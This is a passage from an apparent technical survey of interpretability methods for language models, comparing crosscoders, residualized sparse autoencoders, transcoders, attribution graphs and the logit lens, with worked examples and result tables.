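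Their crosscoder also reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which indicates that the separate dictionaries had learned many of the same features. At large budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. McDougall and colleagues found the same redundancy when they assembled crosscoders for Gemma 3 from single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs produced latents at different layers for roughly the same concept, so they began to skip later latents that resembled earlier ones.

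The sparsity penalty affects how readily a crosscoder merges latents from different layers into one. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each latent's activation by the sum of its direction's lengths over all layers. A latent with length 1 at each of four layers therefore has the same penalty as four single-layer latents of length 1 with the same activation, so merging uses fewer latents but doesn't reduce the penalty. Using the square root of the summed squares instead would halve the merged latent's penalty and encourage features that span layers. The number of "new" features at a layer therefore depends partly on which penalty is used.

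Two other properties matter when a researcher uses a crosscoder to find the layer where a feature first appears. First, in the basic version, a later layer can activate a latent that helps reconstruct an earlier layer, so the latent may appear earlier than the readable feature does. The "weakly causal" crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 avoid this by letting each latent read one layer and reconstruct only that layer and later ones, but they cover just four layers of each model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a latent that is new at layer 31 could come from any of the 15 layers since the previous covered layer. Second, a latent's profile across layers is the same for every token. If a layer removes a feature in some contexts and keeps it in others, a single latent cannot represent both cases.

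### Matching directions and predicting states

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used separate SAEs for states and for component writes, and compared their directions. For a latent in the state after a layer, they found the highest cosine with any latent in the previous state, in the MLP output and in the attention output. They sorted latents into four cases:

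| Match in the previous state | Match in a component write | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature passed through the layer. |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature. |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature. |
| Low | Low | The match does not explain the feature. |

The thresholds for "high" and "low" differ by layer. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of only about 0.08, so chance alone doesn't explain a strong match. The comparison only works if all directions are in the residual stream, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention SAEs instead of using the published ones, which take the heads' outputs before $W_O$ as input.

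They checked the interpretation by recording which matched latents were active at the same time as the later latent. In the first six layers, many features had no active match. The share with an active match only in the MLP output rose briefly around layer 18 and then declined, while the share with a match only in the previous state rose. They read this as a sign that late layers create fewer new features. Few features had an active match in the attention output, though this could be due to the attention SAEs they trained.

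They also removed matched latents from the model's vectors and measured whether the later latent switched off. It switched off more often when they removed the best match than when they removed a random one of the five best, so the ranking is somewhat informative about causation. Removing one match had less effect when matches at other sites were also active. Similar directions still do not prove that one latent produces another, so each match needs to be tested with its own intervention.

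Decoder matching can also misclassify a carried feature as new if the layer rotates it, and it is unsuitable for finding removed features. An MLP erases a feature by adding the opposite direction, which has a cosine near −1 with the feature, so a search for the highest cosine will miss it. A search that starts from latents in the later state will not include the erased feature at all. To find candidates for removal, a researcher could start from latents in the earlier state and look for writes with strongly negative cosines.

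Szablewski and Masiak's linear maps between states, which they call Activation Transport Operators, can recognise a feature that has changed direction. For a map $T$ that spans $k$ layers, they compare the true and predicted values along the direction $d_f$ of a later SAE latent:

$$d_f^\top h_{l+k} \quad \text{and} \quad d_f^\top (T h_l + b)$$

A feature with a high $R^2$ is counted as carried, and one with a low $R^2$ may be new. The test cannot directly show that a feature was removed, because it also starts from a later feature.

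Szablewski and Masiak then replaced real states with predicted ones at five of 256 positions. With maps spanning fewer than five layers, the damage to the model's predictions was below 1.2% of the damage from setting those states to zero. With a ten-layer map, it was 7.1%. Zeroing a state is an extreme comparison, so these figures mainly show that the predicted states keep most of the information the model uses. The $R^2$ scores may also be somewhat optimistic, because the analysis covers about 5% of the latents, chosen for quality, and excludes any with an $R^2$ of −1 or less.

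The table lists what each method would count as new, carried or removed.

| Method | New | Carried | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | A latent switches on at this layer for this token. | The same latent stays on. | The latent switches off. |
| Crosscoder | A latent's direction grows from almost no length. | The direction stays long, though it may turn. | The direction shrinks to almost no length. |
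| Decoder matching | The direction matches a write but not the previous state. | The direction matches the previous state. | The standard search does not detect this. |
| Transport operator | The earlier state predicts the feature badly. | The earlier state predicts the feature well. | The test does not detect this. |

### Training on what an earlier state does not predict

If an earlier state predicts much of a later one, a researcher can subtract the prediction before training. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, do this with residualized sparse autoencoders. They choose a few layers $\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \dots$ and train an ordinary SAE on the centred state at the first. For each later layer, they proceed as follows:

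1. They fit an affine map (a matrix and a constant) that predicts the state from the one at the previous chosen layer.
2. They subtract the prediction, which leaves a remainder: $r_{m+1} = h_{\ell_{m+1}} - (A_m h_{\ell_m} + c_m)$.
3. They rescale the remainders to a standard average size and train an SAE on them.
4. To rebuild the full state, they apply the map to the rebuilt earlier state and add the SAE's output, scaled back to its original size: $\hat h_{\ell_{m+1}} = A_m \hat h_{\ell_m} + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}$.

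The last step forms a chain, so an error at the first layer can pass through every map after it.

Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs trained on the full states, using 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens for each. In Pythia-1.4B they chose layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and allowed 40, 80, 160 or 320 active latents per token. In Gemma 2 9B they chose layers 4, 6 or 8 apart and allowed 160.

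| Test | SAE on states | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: share of state variance explained, over all $k$ | 0.823 to 0.902 | 0.780 to 0.864 |
| Pythia: average highest cosine between directions, $k$ = 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Pythia: probe accuracy with five latents, $k$ = 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Gemma: probe accuracy with five latents, layers 4 apart | 0.865 | 0.901 |
| Gemma: rise in prediction loss when rebuilt states replace all chosen layers in one run | 1.591 to 2.371 | 0.743 to 1.093 |

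ReSAEs explain less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but their dictionaries are less repetitive. Probes limited to five latents also do better with ReSAEs at predicting labels such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story and the language of a text. In Pythia, this advantage almost disappeared at $k$ = 320, which suggests that ordinary SAEs also capture the relevant features once they have enough active latents.

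Replacing states gave mixed results. When each SAE received clean states from an unmodified run, ReSAEs did better in Pythia at every $k$. At $k$ = 320 the model's loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. When the rebuilt state at one layer affected the input to the next SAE, ordinary SAEs did better at very low $k$, while ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues attribute this to capacity, since the chain cannot restore what a very sparse code left out.

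With the same $k$, however, a ReSAE can use more latents than an ordinary SAE to rebuild a state. Its reconstruction of layer 18 draws on the active latents of all four dictionaries in the chain, or about 160 when $k$ is 40, whereas an ordinary SAE uses only its own 40. Some of the improvement in prediction loss may come from these additional latents. Comparing the two methods with the same total number of active latents would show how much.

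ReSAEs also did worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier, so a feature that is easier to read is not always easier to remove cleanly. The researchers switched off the latents most closely tied to the misleading attribute and checked whether the classifier then relied on the correct attribute. Ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight Pythia settings. At $k$ = 160, with latents switched off at every chosen layer, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and ReSAEs scored −0.124.

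### The affine remainder is not the delta

The ReSAE remainder can differ completely from the update. Suppose a layer multiplies a feature by 1.2, raising its strength from 5 to 6. The update contains the feature at a strength of 1. An affine map can learn the factor of 1.2 and predict the new strength exactly, so the remainder contains none of the feature.

The table extends this to other changes. We assume that the earlier state contains a zero-mean feature $f$ and two independent bits $x$ and $y$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the map is the best-fitting affine map.

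| What the layer does | Delta | Affine remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves $f$ alone | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplies $f$ by 1.2 | $0.2f$ | 0 |
| Always removes $f$ | $-f$ | 0 |
| Removes $f$ in a random half of contexts | $-f$ or 0 | $-0.5f$ or $0.5f$ |
| Writes $x$ XOR $y$ in a new direction | 0 or 1 | −0.5 or 0.5 |
| Writes $x$ AND $y$ in a new direction | 0 or 1 | −0.25 or 0.25 |

If a layer removes a feature in every context, the map can learn to multiply that feature by zero, so the removal doesn't appear in the remainder. The delta or the component writes are therefore better for testing whether a layer erases a feature.

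XOR is unchanged in the remainder because no affine function of $x$ and $y$ predicts it better than a constant does. AND is distorted because its best affine prediction, $x/2 + y/2 - 1/4$, accounts for two thirds of its variance. This leaves 0.25 when the bits are equal and −0.25 when they differ, so a dictionary would find the feature "$x$ equals $y$", although the layer wrote "both are 1". A latent learned from a remainder can therefore describe the prediction's error rather than anything the model wrote, and a researcher should check it against the actual update before naming it.

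Poduval and colleagues did not train SAEs on deltas, so their results do not show whether the fitted map is better than subtracting the earlier state. The layers they chose are also several apart, so a remainder mixes the contributions of several attention and MLP blocks.

### Which vectors to train on

The best training target depends on the question:

| Question | Training target |
|---|---|
| Which features are available to later layers at this depth? | States |
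| What did this MLP add, including anything that cancels attention? | MLP writes |
| What did the heads bring from other tokens? | Attention writes |
| What did the whole layer change, including removals? | Block deltas |
| Where does a persistent feature begin and end? | States from many layers, with a crosscoder |
| What is not linearly predictable from an earlier state? | Affine remainders |

The most useful experiment on hidden features would count the latents that a dictionary finds in an update but a comparable dictionary misses in the neighbouring states. None of these studies reports such a count. To get one, a researcher could train SAEs of equal width and sparsity on the mid state, the MLP write and the next state, using the same tokens. Pairing latents by when they are active would be safer than pairing them by direction, because directions drift.

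Some latents will lack a partner simply because SAE training is partly random. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same states from different random starts shows how often this happens. Gemma Scope 2 includes such repeats for one combination of width and sparsity at four layers of each model. If update latents lack a partner much more often than this baseline, the researcher can fit a linear readout from the next state to each unmatched update latent. If the readout works, the feature was readable in the state but the state dictionary missed it, perhaps because it had too few latents. Training a wider state dictionary would test that explanation. If the readout fails, the feature may be masked or cancelled in the state, which makes it a much stronger candidate for a feature that can be found only in the update.

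## Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP's output can find a feature that the MLP writes, but not what in the state caused the MLP to write it. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output, so each latent links something in the state to something in the update.

### Reading and writing directions

Write $x = \mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)$ for the MLP's input and $m_l$ for its write. Other researchers had proposed the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to test it in depth. Their transcoder has one wide hidden layer:

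$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m_l = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$
$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert m_l - \hat m_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

An SAE on the MLP's output has the same loss as a transcoder, but its encoder receives $m_l$ instead of $x$. In a transcoder, row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the reading direction $e_i$, which determines when latent $i$ is active. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the writing direction $d_i$, which the latent adds to the stream.

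Suppose five coordinates of the MLP's input stand for "Michael", "Larry", "Jordan", "Bird" and "basketball". The MLP writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Larry Bird, but not for Michael Bird or Larry Jordan. Ignoring normalisation, a transcoder can do this with two latents. Latent 1 has the reading direction (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), latent 2 has (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), and both have a bias of −1 and the writing direction (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

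| Name | MLP input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Amount written along "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Larry Bird | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Bird | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larry Jordan | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each latent reads two old features and writes a third. A single latent could not cover both players without also being active on at least one mixed name. Before the ReLU, its values for the two real names have the same sum as its values for the two mixed names. If it is active on both real names, that sum is positive, so at least one of the mixed-name values must be positive too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this the parallelogram constraint.

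An SAE on the MLP's output would need only one latent here, because the MLP writes the same thing for both players. This makes it easy to list what the MLP writes, but hides the two separate causes. As in the XOR example, no linear readout of the MLP's input can separate the real names from the mixed ones, but a linear readout can separate them after the MLP's write.

In a model whose true features are known, transcoders recovered them better than SAEs did. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained both tools on an MLP that writes a sparse combination of 8,192 fixed directions. The transcoder scored better on every metric, across three sparsity methods and different numbers of active latents, even though the SAE's input is the vector it has to rebuild. However, the MLP in this test has the same mathematical form as a transcoder, which favours the transcoder and makes the MLP an easier target than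 an ordinary one.

### Following features through the weights

Transcoders make it possible to calculate how one feature affects another in a later layer. On the same token, latent $i$ contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of a later latent $j$. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights, so it describes the connection for all texts (again leaving normalisation aside). With SAEs on both sides of an MLP, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on which neurons are active, so a connection measured on one text may not hold on another.

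Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could work out what a latent detects without reading any text that activates it. They traced the inputs of one latent in GPT-2 small back to early latents for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets. They identified these early latents by multiplying each one's reading direction by the embedding matrix, which shows which words activate it directly. They then guessed that the first latent was active on semicolons between citations, and its strongest examples confirmed the guess.

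"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small has to complete with a later year. When fewer than 24 components of the layer 10 MLP were kept, transcoder latents preserved this behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th latent lowered performance sharply because it raised the scores of all years about equally. A transcoder can therefore describe an MLP compactly and still contain latents that make the description worse.

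### Are transcoder latents easier to interpret?

The evidence depends on where the SAE is. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random latents from a transcoder for Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE that also read the MLP's input. Without knowing the source of each latent, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference when the SAE read the MLP's output. They asked a language model to explain each latent from examples, then tested whether the explanation could predict when the latent was active. A language model judges whole passages in the detection test and highlighted words in the fuzzing test. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the percentage increase in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the MLP's output. Each cell lists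 the SAE, the plain transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order.

| Model | Active latents | Detection | Fuzzing | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
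| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

In a third test, where the language model predicted the strength of each activation, SAEs scored 0.28 to 0.35 and skip transcoders 0.42 to 0.51. Both kinds of transcoder were easier to interpret than the SAEs, but only the skip version did less damage to the model than the SAEs did. The plain transcoder did more damage with 64 active latents than with 32, although the extra latents should allow a better fit, so its training may have gone badly.

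All three interpretability tests measure when a latent is active, which depends on the vector it reads. Part of the transcoders' advantage may therefore come from reading a state instead of an update. Dunefsky and colleagues found a nearly equal result, which supports this explanation, though their sample was small and they judged the latents themselves.

### What a skip connection removes from the latents

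A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat m_l = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no sparsity constraint, so it can represent any linear part of the MLP's computation.

Suppose the state contains "French" along a direction $a$, and the MLP writes half as much along a new direction $b$. A plain transcoder needs a latent that reads $a$ and writes $b$, but a skip transcoder can set $W_{\text{skip}} = 0.5\,b a^\top$ and use no latent. A researcher who lists the active latents would miss that the MLP wrote "French". The skip connection should also capture part of the leak through closed gates, since that leak consists largely of scaled negative copies of the input.

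The skip connection absorbs only information that was already linearly accessible in the MLP's input. A skip transcoder is therefore well suited to finding features that the MLP makes newly accessible, but not to listing everything the MLP wrote. A full list also requires examining $W_{\text{skip}}$. Paulo and colleagues suggested using a singular value decomposition to split it into pairs of input and output directions, but left this for future work. These pairs do not necessarily match individual features, because the output directions are always at right angles to one another and features in superposition are not.

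The skip connection can also change what a latent means, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. If $x$ and $y$ are bits and $u = x + y - 1$, the left side is a latent for "both are 1", while the right side is a linear term plus a latent for "both are 0". Both versions give the same output, but when both bits are rare, the second latent is active on almost every token, so a sparsity limit should favour the first. The choice is less predictable for common features.

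Paulo and colleagues also point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a prediction of the update into a prediction of the next state. If the transcoder reads the stream without normalisation, both predictions have exactly the same reconstruction error and the same best latents. The skip connection carries the old content that can hide a new feature from a state SAE, so that content does not take up latents.

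### Latents that match neurons

Many transcoder latents closely resemble single neurons of the original MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It counted a latent as a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both had cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In a gated MLP, each neuron has two input directions, and a strongly active neuron responds roughly to their sum or difference. In late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary but 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations.

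The remaining latents were less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing width from different random starts and counted the latents with a close match in another run. At a width of about 32,000, 9,800 latents had a match, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. At a width of one million, only 22,000 had a match. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in a very wide transcoder should therefore check whether it also appears in a second training run.

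Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced an MLP with only its most active neurons, passing their combined output through a trained linear map. This kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn has little effect on the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to match the original output probabilities. The standard transcoder loss has no such term, so the comparison favours neurons.

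Transcoder latents did better than neurons on narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the latent and the neuron that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated each one most. The text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. A search that used only neurons would miss most rare, specific features.

### Latents that write to many layers

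Several layers often strengthen the same feature one after another. Ordinary transcoders, with one for each layer, represent this as a chain of similar latents. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder instead, in which a latent reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$z^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}), \qquad \hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z^{k}$$

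JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The loss adds the squared errors of all layers to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert m_l - \hat m_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert w_i^{l} \rVert\, z_i^{l}\big)$$

Here $w_i^l$ joins all of a latent's writing directions into one long vector, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

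A cross-layer transcoder can find features that many layers write weakly. In the earlier example, 25 layers each add a label at a strength of 0.2. Under the simpler SAE penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$, a latent of strength 0.2 doesn't lower the loss of a separate transcoder at any one layer, so none of the 25 will find the label. In a cross-layer transcoder, the 25 writing directions have a combined length of $\sqrt{25} \times 0.2 = 1$, so one latent lowers the loss by $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$.

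However, the latent must be able to predict all 25 writes from the state it reads. No latent at the first layer can do that if attention brings in new evidence for the label at each layer.

### Merging separate steps by mistake

The same reduced penalty on extra writing directions can also lead a cross-layer transcoder to skip steps that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a two-layer model with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs and the second combines them. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its eight first-layer latents work as a lookup table, and four of them directly detect the four inputs for which the answer is true. The real model cannot compute the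 answer without its only second-layer neuron.

A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs. The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, latents in layers 0 and 1 made nearly all of the contribution to the top output. Either skipped steps or correctly merged chains of amplification would produce this pattern.

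Skipped steps are a serious problem when searching for hidden features, because the intermediate results are the features that the output does not reveal. Single-layer transcoders are safer for finding the layer where a feature first appears. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to trace circuits in Qwen3 models, with 163,840 latents per transcoder. They also need less compute than cross-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with two million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor, and one with five million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours.

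### From latents to a graph

An attribution graph shows which latents led to a particular output on one prompt. Its nodes are token embeddings, active latents, reconstruction errors and output logits. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and hold two things fixed at their values from the original run: the attention weights and the number by which each normalisation divides its input. With these fixed, everything between one latent's output and another's input is linear. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

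$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} (d_s^{\,l})^\top J_{l \to t}\, e_t$$

where $J_{l \to t}$ adds up all the routes from layer $l$ to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. It leaves out routes through other MLPs, because those appear in the graph as paths through other latents.

Suppose a latent for "Denmark" at layer 12 has three incoming edges. The numbers are invented. The third column gives the effect per unit of activation after all the fixed steps.

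| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copenhagen" latent at layer 1, same token | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Capital city" latent at an earlier token, through attention | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction error at layer 9 | – | – | 0.3 |

The edges add up to 2.1, which is the latent's activation if its threshold is below 2.1. "Copenhagen" stays in the residual stream from layer 1 to layer 12. SAEs on the states $h_2$ to $h_{12}$ could show it as eleven separate nodes. The attribution graph shows it as one node with one long edge, because layers that don't change a feature add nothing to it for a transcoder to predict.

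Single-layer transcoders do repeat the feature if intermediate layers strengthen it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction shown in the longer one, where "Copenhagen" latents activate "Denmark" latents and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers.

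The third row of the table is an **error node**, the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. Adding the errors back makes the replacement model match the original exactly on this prompt. However, an error node has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In a request for malware disguised with random capitals and scrambled letters, nearly all nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

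Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, provide an open library for finding such circuits.

### How closely the replacements match the model

Without the error corrections, the best cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This transcoder had 10 million latents, about 88 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

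Two further scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that avoids error nodes entirely. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from non-error nodes. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for single-layer transcoders. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

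The length of the paths could explain this pattern. If 80% of the input at every step comes from nodes other than errors, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore get a much higher replacement score without predicting each write much better. How a transcoder divides its active latents among layers also has a small effect on both scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested this on 100 prompts and found that a shared limit of 360 active latents per token across all layers, compared with separate limits for each layer with the same total, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008.

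A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a latent in both, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged considerably over further layers. The graph still ranked effects fairly well. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the model was 0.72.

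### Cancelled writes and inactive latents

A transcoder can show a cancellation that is not visible in the next state. If an MLP subtracts what attention has just written, a transcoder latent can read that content in the mid state and write its opposite. The attribution graph then has a node for the removal, but not for the attention write.

A cross-layer transcoder may also hide this kind of event. Suppose one latent adds a direction at layer 3 and subtracts it again at layer 5. A target at layer 4 receives an edge from the first write. The edge to a target at layer 8 combines both writes, which cancel, so the feature can look irrelevant. The latent's writing directions still show both steps, so a researcher looking for short-lived features should examine those directions layer by layer.

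Cancellation can also distort the scores used to decide which nodes to keep. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. If the edges into a latent are +5, −5 and +1, the first two receive 45% each and the third receives 9%, even though the first two cancel out. These scores are reasonable for judging what would happen if one of the first two disappeared, but misleading as an account of what activated the latent.

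Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" latents that are suppressed when a question is about a well-known person, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing that graph with one for a question about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

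### What happens to attention

Because attention weights are fixed, an attribution graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended there. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not how attention selected that name. Attention outputs also have no nodes of their own, so a feature that heads create by copying and combining information appears only as part of an edge, unless a later MLP responds to it.

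An SAE trained on attention outputs can supply the missing nodes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used such SAEs to trace circuits through attention layers. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues combined such SAEs with a cross-layer transcoder and found this only moderately useful because the new nodes often resembled ones already in the graph.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to replace attention itself. They first trained a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate one attention layer. Some heads were interpretable, but training problems led them to set the approach aside. They had more success with **multitoken transcoders**, in which each latent reads a feature at one token, moves it with a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes at another token. When they restricted each latent to a single head, they needed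 two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error. This suggests that many attention features are spread over several heads, so a search through the writes of individual heads could miss them. These results are preliminary, and a multitoken transcoder still takes the attention patterns as given.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the patterns by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

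$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j\, (v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the strengths of features at the attending token and the attended token, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights for comparing tokens. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair included a feature for names of aunts and uncles, which was active on the earlier "Sally". When the researchers removed that feature from the calculation in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

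To include heads in their graphs, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to SAEs on the state at every layer. One reason is that with 32 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, there are $33^5$, or about 39 million, possible paths across just five layers. With nodes at every layer, each edge crosses only one layer. They also tried multitoken transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, but errors accumulated in the stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. The drawbacks of using states are that effects through MLPs are no longer linear and that a feature that stays in the stream can again appear as a node at every layer.

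*HeadVis* (2026), by Luger, Kamath and colleagues, uses the same decomposition in a tool for studying individual heads. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, made the tool available for 37 models. Luger and colleagues found that a head can do several unrelated things. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two halves of years, links the parts of long words, and helps to measure line length. They consider another head only partly understood. In 98% of 185 test sentences, it attended more strongly from a country to a foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, but many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this rule.

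In one of those examples, a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The decomposition showed that "a" carried a feature for Zambia, which the word itself does not suggest. Luger and colleagues traced the feature to an earlier head that attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote the feature into the state at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The feature was readable in the state at "a", but explaining how it got there required looking at the earlier head's update.

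## Reading states and updates as words: the logit lens and direct logit attribution

Probes need labelled examples, and someone has to work out what each dictionary latent means. A vocabulary lens avoids both steps by describing a vector with words from the model's own output vocabulary. The simplest one is the **logit lens**, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were the last one:

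$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_l)$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result is a list of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities.

The logit lens score of an ambiguous word does not show which meaning the model represents. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3.5-2B, where the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". To identify the meaning, the paper trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of $W_U$ and splits each word's score into contributions from features that many words share. In this example, the leading features concerned software defects.

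### Choosing a scale for an update

An update $u$ has the same width as a state, so the same formula works on it. But the normalisation divides a vector by its own size, and an update is usually much smaller than the state it joins. A researcher can either give the update its own scale or use the scale of the final state $h_L$:

$$\underbrace{W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(u)}_{\text{own scale}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{W_U(\gamma \odot u)}{s}, \quad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_{L,i}^2 + \epsilon}}_{\text{final state's scale}}$$

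The second version gives the update's direct contribution to the model's output scores. (If the final normalisation is a LayerNorm, the researcher also subtracts the update's mean and counts the learned shift once, as a separate term.)

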